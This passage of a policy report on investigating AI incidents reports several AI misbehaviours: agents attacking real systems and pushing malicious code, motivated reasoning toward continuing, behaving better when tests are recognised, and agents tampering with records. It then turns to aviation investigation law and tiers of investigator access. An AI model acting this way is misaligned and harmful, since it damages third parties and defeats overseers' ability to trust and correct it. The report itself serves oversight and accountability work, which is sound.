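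Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the test. Clearer information about who was real might have prevented the attack if it took them for characters and attacked for that reason, but would not have been enough if it would also have attacked people it knew were real. In August, AISI could not be certain from the test records when the agent understood that its actions were real, and called the picture mixed.

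In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the question for AISI by rerunning the model. On long tasks, the software around a model regularly replaces the earlier record with a summary so that the model can keep going. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access generated realistic results for its actions. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the rules.

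With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it still attacked when it continued the task, and even with all 16 additions it attacked in every sample. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be about 4% to 30%, but the prohibition clearly had a large effect, while telling the model that its target was real did not.

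A simple mistake about the target does not adequately explain these results. Järviniemi and colleagues go further, describing the model's thinking as "motivated reasoning", in which it tends to reach whatever conclusion lets it continue. They listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument and counted how often these appeared when they asked various models whether the maintainer was real. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such files too. Every invalid argument they found favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated, and Mythos 5 made the most. This is good evidence of bias, but it is less direct than the attack counts because it depends on the model's own statements and on the researchers' judgement of what is invalid.

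They also tested eight models, including Mythos 5, in 100 simulated scenarios to see whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 8% or less for the others. Two newer Anthropic models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 1% and 0.3% of runs.

The reruns did not show why the newer models did better. Better training might have made them more careful, or they might have behaved better because they recognised that their conduct was being tested. They were much more likely to recognise this than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say that they lacked the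 training information needed to explain the causes confidently. By the disclosure test above, the minimum set should therefore include some of that information for anyone who wants to know whether the problem has gone away.

Anthropic did its own study of the same incident, and the two teams shared their findings. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 test runs. Anthropic analysed the most serious transcript in depth and the other eight separately. A few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts, and a larger group worked from redacted versions.

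Anthropic had already reversed a conclusion about other incidents. In July it disclosed three cases in which Claude models had attacked real systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Because their reasoning kept referring to a simulation, Anthropic concluded that they had probably believed they were in one, and that the incidents were closer to operational failures. In September, after further experiments, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude had said it believed.

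For that second assessment, the researchers restarted the models from points within the original transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software store where 15 systems installed it, mostly carried on when they made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Opus 4.7, had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised this. An unreleased research model had stopped on its own in the original run once it realised that its target was real, but it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

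The reruns revealed three different patterns in the three incidents, although all had begun with the same configuration error and one explanation had seemed to cover them in July. A clear statement of what was off limits might have restrained Opus 4.7, but Anthropic could not have relied on the research model to stop again.

### Do investigators need the weights?

Nearly all of this evidence came from sending a model altered inputs and reading its outputs. AISI's replays relied on seeing the full chain of thought and having the hacking filters switched off. This is more access than ordinary customers get, but the method did not require AISI to have the weights. In its proposal, METR likewise asks for the ability to run the models.

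Investigators can use a model's weights by sending instructions to a computer that another party controls, so there is no extra copy to steal. Deeper experiments need access to the weights, but investigators can run those on the developer's computers too.

One such experiment examines activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text, which might reveal whether the model's internal state matches what it writes. Anthropic examined the activations of Mythos 5 and found weak signs that some of its statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or more confident than that state suggested. Access to such sensitive material therefore added little, and the case against Mythos 5 would stand without it. In the invented payment case, an investigator could do without activations unless the model's answers and behaviour conflicted in a way that reruns could not explain.

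Fine-tuning, or training an existing model a little further, can help show whether a proposed repair works. An investigator could have the developer apply the repair to a copy of the model, then test the copy on situations the developer had not seen. Anthropic did something similar when it added more alignment exercises to its training and found that biased reasoning declined on a separate test. To confirm that finding, an outsider would need to choose the test and see the results, but could leave the training to the developer.

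An investigator who wants to know when a tendency appeared may need earlier checkpoints, but training transcripts can sometimes answer the question more easily. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training transcripts, but the rate did not rise as training went on, which suggests that the training exercises were not directly rewarding it. OpenAI saw cheating increase during a run that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack. But transcripts show only how a model behaved on the exercises it received. If none resembled the incident, the investigator would have to run earlier checkpoints on a reconstruction of it.

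Ablation, which here means retraining the model without the suspect data, is the most direct way to show that the data caused a behaviour, but it is very expensive for a large model. Retraining from a checkpoint saved shortly before the data was introduced would cost less than starting from scratch. Even then, an investigator should ask for ablation only when the answer would change what the developer has to repair.

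Using a model on its developer's machines has drawbacks. The developer may be able to see which theories the investigator is testing, and can withdraw the model, as OpenAI did with its research model. The investigator also has to verify that the model on offer is the one that caused the incident. These are good reasons for someone to preserve the weights and for the investigator to have guaranteed use of them, including for new kinds of test the developer has not approved, but they do not require giving every investigator a copy.

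A copy would not guarantee an answer either. Anthropic had the weights, the training data and the staff who did the training. It searched its models and data as far back as the Claude 4 series for the origin of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

### Is there a fixed minimum?

Some experienced evaluators would reject the idea of a minimum set of disclosures, because investigators discover what they need only as they work. Apollo Research argues that meaningful outside testing requires giving evaluators the same access as employees. An employee who notices something odd can look into it at once, without justifying the request to the company under examination.

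Anthropic's own search supports this view. For its July disclosure, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, it found more that the scan had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude, and the search found no other case as serious. An outsider given only the transcripts scanned for the July disclosure would have missed the fourth incident. The investigators at OpenAI also had to abandon some of their early ideas after seeing a larger set of transcripts.

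An investigator who receives only the items needed to tell four known causes apart may never think of a fifth. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* credits Rohin Shah with the point that investigators use the chain of thought to find out which questions to ask. Even a perfect device for answering yes-or-no questions about a model would not be enough, because someone first has to think of the right question.

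The payment case could easily have a fifth explanation. Suppose the agent's reasoning just before the payment includes the words "bank change approved, see note of 3 March". None of the four explanations accounts for that note. An attacker may have planted it in the agent's memory months earlier, as Pustozerova and colleagues warn, so the investigator now needs the memory log, which was not in the original set. The test still works, because a new plausible cause adds a new item to the set, but only if someone has kept the log and the investigator knows it exists.

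The objection therefore rules out any fixed list, so companies using the test should preserve far more than they expect to disclose. They should first give the investigator a catalogue of what they hold, with dates and gaps, because investigators can't request records they don't know exist. The agreement should also let the investigator ask for more after showing that a new cause is plausible. Anthropic's agreement with METR on the four incidents partly meets these recommendations. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and permits employees to share confidential information. The first term is eight weeks and can be extended by mutual agreement. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but the wording allows Anthropic to refuse an extension.

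Apollo's approach is more practical for some incidents. When hundreds of agents have been active for weeks inside a developer's own systems, there are so many plausible causes that requesting records one at a time could take too long to be worthwhile. Employee-level access would be quicker, provided the developer can protect unrelated secrets in other ways. A single mistaken payment does not justify that much access, because an investigator can start with an email, a log line and a few hundred reruns, and ask for more if two causes are still plausible.

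## How do air accident investigators obtain and protect secret evidence?

In 2026, AI developers could refuse outside investigators who asked for more evidence about an incident. Air accident investigators rarely face such refusals, because the law gives them access to almost anything an airline or manufacturer holds. But the law also limits what they can publish and how litigants can use the evidence.

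### Prevention as the only purpose

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation, sets the basic rules. It makes preventing accidents the "sole objective" of an investigation and rules out apportioning blame or liability (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). Prosecutors can still charge a pilot and passengers can still sue an airline, but only in separate proceedings.

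Each country must have an investigation authority that is independent of its aviation regulator, because the regulator may have contributed to an accident by approving a bad design or overlooking a bad practice. The authority must produce a preliminary report of the facts within 30 days and a public final report within 12 months, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a summary by the international pilots' federation, IFALPA. If the authority misses the 12-month deadline, it must issue a public statement on each anniversary of the accident.

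Annex 13 protects cockpit recordings, witness statements, medical details and the investigators' own draft conclusions from use for any other purpose, including a trial. A designated authority can lift the protection if it decides, in what is known as the balancing test, that disclosure matters more than the harm it could do to the current investigation and later ones. According to training slides from ICAO, the UN agency that maintains the Annex, each country chooses who applies the test and should consider bodies other than courts. The chosen body must first find that nobody can establish a material fact without the record, and only then weighs the factors for and against disclosure. That first condition resembles the disclosure test for AI evidence above.

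According to older ICAO guidance, the purpose of the secrecy is to keep safety information available. People who expect their words to be read out in court will say less. But the strength of the protection depends on national law. Worldwide implementation of legal protection for cockpit recordings was about 49% as of October 2020, according to slides published by SKYbrary (2020).

In the European Union, Regulation 996/2010 turns much of Annex 13 into law that binds every member state directly. Investigators get immediate access to the site and the recorders even if a prosecutor has opened a case, and each country must have an agreement in place on how investigators and prosecutors will work together. The regulation has its own balancing test for protected records. Unlike American law, it does not bar the use of finished reports in civil claims for damages. In 2014, when the regulation still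 applied in Britain, the English Court of Appeal let a bereaved family rely on an official accident report in such a claim.

### What the NTSB can demand

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, or "the Board") is an independent US agency that investigates civil air accidents and some accidents on roads, railways, pipelines and water. It determines a probable cause and makes recommendations, but it does not regulate. The aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can decline its recommendations.

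An aircraft operator must preserve evidence even before the Board asks for it. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), the operator of an aircraft in a reportable accident must keep the wreckage, the recorders and all records of operation and maintenance until the Board takes custody or releases them. It must also keep its internal documents and memoranda about the accident. Nobody may move the wreckage except to rescue people, protect the public or prevent further damage, and anyone who must move it should photograph or sketch it first if possible.

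Investigators can then enter the site, copy records and correspondence of any date, take possession of wreckage and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can subpoena witnesses, medical records and personal electronic devices, and a federal court can enforce the subpoena. The U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section extends these powers to any "process, control, or facility" related to the investigation, so an investigator can examine how a factory works as well as the part it made. The Board alone decides when and how anyone tests the evidence. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies, except in cases of suspected crime.

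### Companies as parties to the investigation

The Board does not employ experts on every aircraft component, so it invites organisations to join an investigation as "parties" and lend it their technical staff. Only organisations whose employees, activities or products were involved in the accident can join, and only the FAA has a right to. Their representatives can't be lawyers or act for claimants or insurers. Where practicable, they also shouldn't have been directly involved in the accident.

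The NTSB has each party to an investigation sign an agreement not to withhold anything relevant. A company that reviews its own conduct after the accident must tell the investigators and hand over what it finds. The company may share what it learns from the investigation with employees who need the information to fix a safety problem, but it needs permission to release anything to outsiders before the NTSB does.

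Parties check the investigators' factual reports for accuracy. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, parties take no part in analysing the evidence or writing the final report, but they can propose findings and recommendations. The Board publishes these proposals in the public docket, its file of evidence, so anyone can compare what a manufacturer proposed with what the Board decided.

### What happens to the secrets

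Under 49 U.S.C. 1114, *Disclosure, availability, and use of information*, the public can obtain the records the Board receives unless an exception applies. One exception covers trade secrets, and Congress widened it in May 2024 to cover other confidential information. A company marks each page it considers confidential. The Board can still publish the contents if it needs them to support a key finding, a recommendation or the probable cause. It must normally give the company at least ten days' notice and a chance to object, but the company cannot block publication.

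Cockpit recordings have stricter protection. The Board never publishes the audio, and its *Cockpit Voice Recorder Handbook for Aviation Accident Investigation* (2019) warns employees that they face discipline for unauthorised release. But the Board must publish the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, at a public hearing or when most of the other factual reports enter the docket.

Another section of the U.S. Code (49 U.S.C. 1154) bars the use of any part of a Board report on an accident as evidence in a claim for damages arising from that accident. According to Alan Armstrong Law, an American law practice, a Board regulation separates the Board's own report, which contains its conclusions, from the factual reports of its investigators. Litigants may use the factual reports, so a family suing an airline can rely on the measurements and maintenance records but has to prove the cause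 for itself.

| Evidence | What the Board publishes | What someone suing for damages can use |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' factual reports | Normally everything, in the public docket | The published facts |
| Trade secrets and other confidential business information | What it needs to support a key finding, after notice to the company | Whatever a court orders released, with its confidentiality protected |
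| Cockpit voice recordings | Relevant parts of the transcript, but no audio | The published parts, and more only if a judge finds that a fair trial requires it |
| The Board's final report, including the probable cause | Everything | Nothing |

These limits make it easier for companies to accept being compelled to give evidence, because handing it to the Board does not mean handing it to competitors, and the Board's opinion cannot decide a damages claim. The limits are less reassuring to anyone who fears prosecution, since the ban on using reports covers only civil claims for damages. That fear matters because a subpoena is much less effective at getting engineers to volunteer suspicions than at obtaining documents. At a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, legislators considered whether companies and their employees would withhold information that prosecutors might use, and heard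 that some people wanted the Board to be able to grant limited immunity.

### Flight 1282

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 as it climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The aircraft landed safely, with eight people slightly hurt. Its cockpit voice recorder ran for as long as it had power, overwriting any sound more than two hours old. The airline's manual told crews to pull the recorder's circuit breaker after an accident, but nobody did so in time. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), the surviving audio began about an hour and twenty minutes after the blowout, more than an hour after the aircraft had landed.

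The Board could still work out why the plug came off, but it could not fully explain the confusion that followed, when the captain and a flight attendant repeatedly failed to reach each other over the interphone. Loud noise was one cause, but there may have been others. The recording might have shown whether the remedy was new equipment, new procedures or better training.

The Board lists 22 investigations since October 2018 that were hampered because a recorder had overwritten the cockpit audio. It asked the FAA in 2002 to make airlines protect recordings after an incident, and in 2018 to require recorders that keep 25 hours. Carrier Management (2024) reported after the blowout that ICAO had been calling for 25-hour recorders on new aircraft since 2016, and that Europe already required them. Congress required them in May 2024 and gave airlines six years to refit their existing aircraft.

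Another record that investigators needed had never been made. Boeing's workers had opened the plug in the factory to reach some faulty rivets, which meant taking out the four bolts that held it down. Boeing's rules required them to write this up, but nobody did, and no employee told investigators who had opened it. A subpoena couldn't produce a record that didn't exist, so the Board relied on damage to the fittings, a Boeing photograph of the closed plug with hardware missing, and an experiment. Investigators took the bolts out of the undamaged plug on the other side of the aircraft and found that it stayed in place. A pull of 120 pounds didn't move it, though two people pulling harder did. This helped explain how the aircraft had made 154 flights without the bolts. The experiment was similar to rerunning an AI model with one thing changed.

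The Board also wanted to survey Boeing's workers about safety culture, but a strike halted production for seven weeks. By December 2024 the Board thought the answers would no longer describe the factory as it was in September 2023, when Boeing built the aircraft, so it dropped the survey.

Boeing was a party to the investigation, along with the FAA, the airline, the fuselage maker Spirit AeroSystems and three unions. On 25 June 2024 a Boeing executive gave reporters unpublished information and the company's views on the cause. Two days later the Board announced penalties, which are described in NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024). Boeing remained a party but lost access to the information the investigation produced. The Board said it would subpoena any records it needed and would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing in August.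 Unlike the other participants, Boeing could not ask questions at the hearing.

Newsday pointed out that the Board could not fine Boeing for this. Its regulations allow civil penalties for some other violations, but in 2022 the maximum was $1,850. The Board also promised to pass details of the press briefing to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating Boeing. Helping a fraud investigation is awkward for an investigation meant to blame nobody, although the details concerned the briefing and not the evidence about the door plug.

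### Tesla's removal

The Board had been harsher with Tesla. On 23 March 2018 a Tesla Model X crashed near Mountain View, California, and Tesla joined the investigation as a party. It then broke the rules by releasing crash data. On 6 April the Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, reminded Elon Musk that the Board would normally remove a company for another breach, and Musk said Tesla wanted to stay. Around 10 April Tesla issued a statement that speculated about the cause. The NTSB (2018) confirmed in a letter of 12 April that it had revoked Tesla's status as a party, though it continued to work with Tesla on two other investigations.

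Tesla gave a different account. In Fortune (2018)'s timeline, the company announced on 11 April that it had withdrawn, because an agreement that kept information from the public for more than a year was "unacceptable". It also accused the Board of releasing incomplete information itself. Sumwalt's letter describes telling Musk of the Board's decision. Whoever ended the arrangement, Tesla's complaint about the delay was reasonable, since the Board did not adopt its final report until February 2020. The rule against early statements still makes sense, because a manufacturer that speaks first can choose the facts that favour it while the other parties must stay silent.

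### Who can read the data?

Tesla's cars also exposed a weakness in the Board's powers. In its report on an earlier fatal crash, at Williston, Florida, in 2016, the Board explained that no commercially available tool could read the data the car had stored. Investigators had the data, but they had to rely on Tesla, the company whose driving system they were investigating, to convert it with its own software.

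According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises American statutes, the Board can require operators, equipment makers and their suppliers to hand over recordings and to help promptly with reading them. It can also demand the design and performance data it needs for its own simulations. Investigators can use those data to check whether the manufacturer's account of an accident is physically plausible, though they may still have to trust the manufacturer about what a particular signal means.

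The main criticism of the party system concerns this same dependence. RAND, a research institute, studied the NTSB in *Safety in the Skies* (1999) and observed that the companies helping an investigation are often the ones that victims' families will sue. These companies have a strong interest in the Board's conclusions, and their engineers help gather the facts those conclusions rest on. RAND recommended that the Board make more use of independent experts, such as those in government laboratories and universities.

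The Board replies that it needs technical knowledge that only the parties have. In a statement attached to the flight 1282 report, Board member J. Todd Inman wrote that the process brings in critical data from many sources while the Board keeps its independence. That investigation's outcome supports him. Boeing's engineers helped analyse the forces on the door plug, yet the Board named Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight as the probable cause and also criticised the FAA. But any metallurgist can examine the marks that missing bolts leave. The criticism is stronger where the manufacturer has to interpret the evidence, as with Tesla's data. In such cases, RAND's remedy would help only if the outside experts could also get the manufacturer's tools.

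### How much of this would work for AI?

The Board can take a door plug to its laboratory and give it back when it has finished. Model weights are harder to return because, unlike wreckage, they can easily be copied, and the developer can't be sure that the investigator hasn't kept a copy. But copying lets a developer save the exact model involved in an incident and go on selling its product, while an airline has to do without its aircraft. Investigators can also repeat an experiment on the model hundreds of times without wearing it out.

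AI incident investigators seldom need a copy of the weights, so the Board's control over testing is the power most worth giving them. With that authority, an investigator could have ordered supervised tests, on OpenAI's own machines, of the model the company locked away after the Hugging Face attack.

A bigger difference is who holds the evidence. In aviation, the airline, the manufacturer, its suppliers and the unions each know part of what happened, and each has reason to correct the others. The countries involved can also send their own investigators. OpenAI, by contrast, held the transcripts, the message board, the model and the training records. Hugging Face was the obvious outside check, since it had its own view of what the agents did on its servers. Under the Board's rules, it could have been a party because its products were involved. An AI investigation should include the victim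 for the same reason, along with any company that deployed the model or rented out the computers.

This also weakens the Board's preferred penalty, which is to cut a company off from the investigation's findings. When the Board did this to Boeing, the company lost information it could not get elsewhere. An AI developer that already has all the evidence would lose very little, so an investigator would need real fines or quick enforcement by a court.

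Airliners also carry flight recorders that meet common standards, and the one on flight 1282 yielded more than 68 hours of data without difficulty. AI developers have no agreed standard for what an agent's log must contain or for its format. Much as with Tesla in 2016, outsiders can read the data only with the company's help. Aviation's experience suggests that a standard will take years to develop, and that it will be of limited use if a log can overwrite itself before anyone notices an incident.

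Some of aviation's secrecy would be misplaced in AI investigations. Cockpit recordings are confidential because they contain private conversations, and crews who feared publication might talk less freely or resist recording. Those reasons apply to interviews with a developer's staff and to users' conversations with a model, but not to an agent's chain of thought. Even with cockpit recordings, the Board must publish the relevant parts of the transcript, whereas OpenAI could decide how much of its agents' reasoning the public saw.

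Several of these rules could apply to AI incidents with little change. The duty to preserve evidence would have mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI wiped the agents' earlier message board. A rule like the Board's would have let OpenAI act at once to stop the agents, but required it to copy the messages first. The rule would have to cover near misses, because the attack on Hugging Face had not yet happened when OpenAI wiped the messages.

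The requirement to share internal reviews would have helped too. OpenAI's account of how agents tampered with their records seemed to contradict the account by Wijk and colleagues, who first saw OpenAI's version when it became public. If OpenAI had been a party to an NTSB investigation, it would have had to give investigators its findings while they were still working.

A company's right to comment, but not to veto, would also suit AI, as would the ban on using an investigator's conclusions in a claim for damages. The ban would disadvantage claimants fairly little if the factual record became public, because they could hire their own experts to interpret it. It is harder to say how much more candid the ban would make companies. American companies are both protected by the ban and under threat of subpoena, so we cannot tell from their behaviour which matters more.

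AI investigators would need to report faster than aviation investigators do. The Board took more than seventeen months to report on flight 1282, and many 737s of the same design were still flying when it did. By the time the UK AI Security Institute published its replays of Mythos 5, Anthropic already had a successor model. A final report that took a year might describe a model that nobody uses, although its training methods could still be in use. Aviation's 30-day preliminary report would suit AI better. The rule of silence should also be looser, so that a developer can warn other companies about a dangerous behaviour without waiting for the investigator's permission.

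## How can access be divided into tiers?

AI developers in 2026 had no rules like aviation's, so they decided for themselves how much to show investigators, and most offered partial access. Access tiers name the levels of partial access, so that a developer can agree to one without agreeing to all of them and readers can tell how much an investigator saw.

### From customers to auditors

The idea began as a way of distributing AI models. In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed "structured access" as an alternative to publishing a model's weights. The developer keeps the model on its own computers, and people use it through an interface that limits what they can do. This makes theft and misuse harder, but it gives outside researchers only the same limited access as customers. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what access different kinds of research need and suggested that developers give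 researchers an interface with more functions than the commercial one.

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, applied the same reasoning to audits. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading private models could do little more than send in questions and read the answers. The paper distinguishes five kinds of access:

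- Black-box: auditors choose the inputs and see the outputs.
- Grey-box: they also see some internal information, such as activations or the probabilities from which the model picks each next word.
- White-box: they have the whole model, including its weights. They can fine-tune it and compute gradients, which show how a small change in an input or a weight would alter the output.
- De facto white-box: they can run any process they like on the model but cannot copy the weights.
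- Outside-the-box: they see the material around the model, such as source code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

Casper and colleagues criticized black-box audits for several reasons. A model accepts so many possible inputs that auditors can try only a tiny share of them. Auditors also can't study the model separately from the filters around it. And a developer that knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

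The number of possible inputs matters less after an incident, because investigators already have one that led to harm and can vary it. The inability to separate the model from its filters becomes a bigger problem, because the two need different repairs. Another reason for internal access is that a model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in real use (Apollo Research, 2026). Investigators could therefore clear a model that was at fault if their replay looks artificial. Activations might expose this, though Anthropic found only weak signals when it examined those of Mythos 5.

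In Casper and colleagues' comparison of techniques, de facto white-box access allows everything that full white-box access does except copying the weights, so the highest tiers need not involve handing over a copy. It also follows that no amount of access to the model replaces outside-the-box access, because an investigator could have the weights and still not know whether training had rewarded the behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute was in roughly this position when it could rerun Mythos 5 but lacked the training information to explain the behaviour. METR and Redwood had the opposite problem at OpenAI, where they had over a thousand transcripts but could not run the main model.

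By 2025 researchers were asking how to provide deeper access safely. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box*, considered threats to remote evaluations and safeguards for both the evaluators and the developer's data. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, pointed out that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that lose their value once the developer sees them. Incident investigators similarly need to keep the theory they are testing secret, because a developer that can read their queries can prepare its defence.

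By early 2026, some developers were giving outside evaluators more than black-box access. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought.

### Six tiers

The table below combines these categories with the access that investigators and evaluators received in 2026. It is a suggested scheme that does not bind any developer.

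| Tier | Questions it can answer | What can leak | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public traces that agents leave on websites and other open services | Whether something happened, and roughly how | Nothing of the developer's, but perhaps a victim's data or a method of attack | Warn the affected sites before publishing |
| 2. Documents, transcripts and selected interviews | What happened in what order, what the model had read, and which safeguards were on | Personal data and some methods | Redacted copies, with the originals in a secure room |
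| 3. Queries to the exact model, in its original scaffold | Which features of the situation changed the behaviour | The model's skills, if a rival trains on enough of its answers, and dangerous help if the filters are off | Named users, a cap on queries and simulated targets |
| 4. Grey-box experiments | How likely the model was to act otherwise, and whether its internal state fits its words | Clues to the model's design | Investigators take away results but not the raw numbers |
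| 5. White-box experiments, including on earlier checkpoints | When a tendency appeared, and whether a repair works | The weights, if anyone can copy them | The model stays on computers that prevent copying |
| 6. Employee-like access | How training and staff decisions contributed, and what nobody had thought to ask | Methods, unrelated plans and users' data | Vetting, company laptops, and a waiting period before joining a competitor |

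Tier 1 access needs no permission. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists five cases that the non-profit and its volunteers pieced together from agents' activity on the public internet. In September 2026, Transluce described early rogue agents and attempted hacks that it found through urlquery.net, a site that scans web addresses. A week later, it reported agents using aggressive techniques to reach public data on American and Canadian government websites. In another case, someone's automated workflow analysed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from a well-known AI test, and split its code across 42 web addresses.

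The main strength of this work is that a developer can't prevent it by withholding its own records. It can also reveal incidents that the developer has missed. But for two of the five cases, including the Garner one, Transluce lists the model and its operator as unknown, so nobody knows which company to ask for the transcripts. In a third, volunteers named the models (versions of MiniMax, GLM and Grok) that had tried to get past websites' bot checks during benchmark runs, but could not establish that any had succeeded. Public traces are good for detecting an incident and checking a developer's chronology, but they provide little evidence of why an agent acted as it did.

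At tier 3, the scaffold (the software around the model) matters as much as the model. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has warned that testing the model alone can miss the scaffold's effects, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). An investigator who queries the right model through the public chat interface could easily get a reassuring answer that is irrelevant to the incident.

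Grey-box access can greatly reduce the number of reruns investigators need. Suppose an agent deleted a database, and 200 reruns from just before the deletion never reproduce it. The true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. If investigators can see the model's probabilities, they can restore the exact context in which it wrote the command and check how likely that command was. A probability of 0.9 would mean that the model had already made the decision in its earlier reasoning, so investigators would examine that next. A probability of 0.001 would suggest that the command was an unlikely sample. These figures cover only one route to the deletion, and the model might have reached it by others, so investigators would still need reruns to estimate the overall risk.

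The tiers are numbered only roughly by sensitivity, and an investigation doesn't have to pass through every one. At tier 2, investigators could read the changed system instructions that caused Grok's "white genocide" remarks. To answer a question about training data, they might go straight from tier 2 to a supervised search of the training records, without experimenting on the model's internals.

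### What employee-like access means

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". That month Anthropic agreed to let METR investigate the four incidents from Claude's hacking tests, but that investigation covers only those incidents and runs for a limited time.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) describes a broader arrangement. EconoTimes reported that six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace in Anthropic's offices, and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Syzov's Ukrainian-language article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026) says that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. METR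 can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, subject to redactions in categories set in advance.

METR's study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research gives some idea of what such access can produce, although it was not an incident investigation and began two months before the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and the use of AI. In an accompanying review, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only Anthropic's public report would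 have had far less basis for that disagreement.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check most of the basis for METR's conclusions. Employee-like access gives a few outsiders a better understanding, but the public still has to trust them.

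Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, that some of them have close social ties to AI companies' employees, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has given METR. Gyges is right about revocation. A bank cannot remove its examiners, but Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, and only the embarrassment of doing so would deter it. That might be enough in ordinary times, but it would be weakest after an incident bad enough to threaten the company.

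Apollo Research wants evaluators inside the company. It argues that dangerous behaviour can arise long before release, and that many risks depend on the controls and habits around the model, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how staff respond to an alert. An investigator can't learn from access to a model why OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue after the alert of 27 June, but someone who knew the staff and could read their messages might find out within a day.

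They probably couldn't do so under OpenAI's new programme. Sam Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September too. On 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced pilots with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings. Their terms differ:

- Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will study whether models try to subvert human control, using training checkpoints, relevant training data and monitoring records.
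- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks to assess OpenAI's alignment tests. It can use a handful of models, with their raw reasoning, and read many transcripts from earlier runs.
- Goodfire will analyse models' internals during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team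 must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This rule would give an employee who wanted to report a manager's mistake good reason to keep quiet.

OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. These pilots still give outsiders more access than they usually had a year earlier. Apollo has much of the table's tier 5 and a small part of tier 6.

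### When should a case move up?

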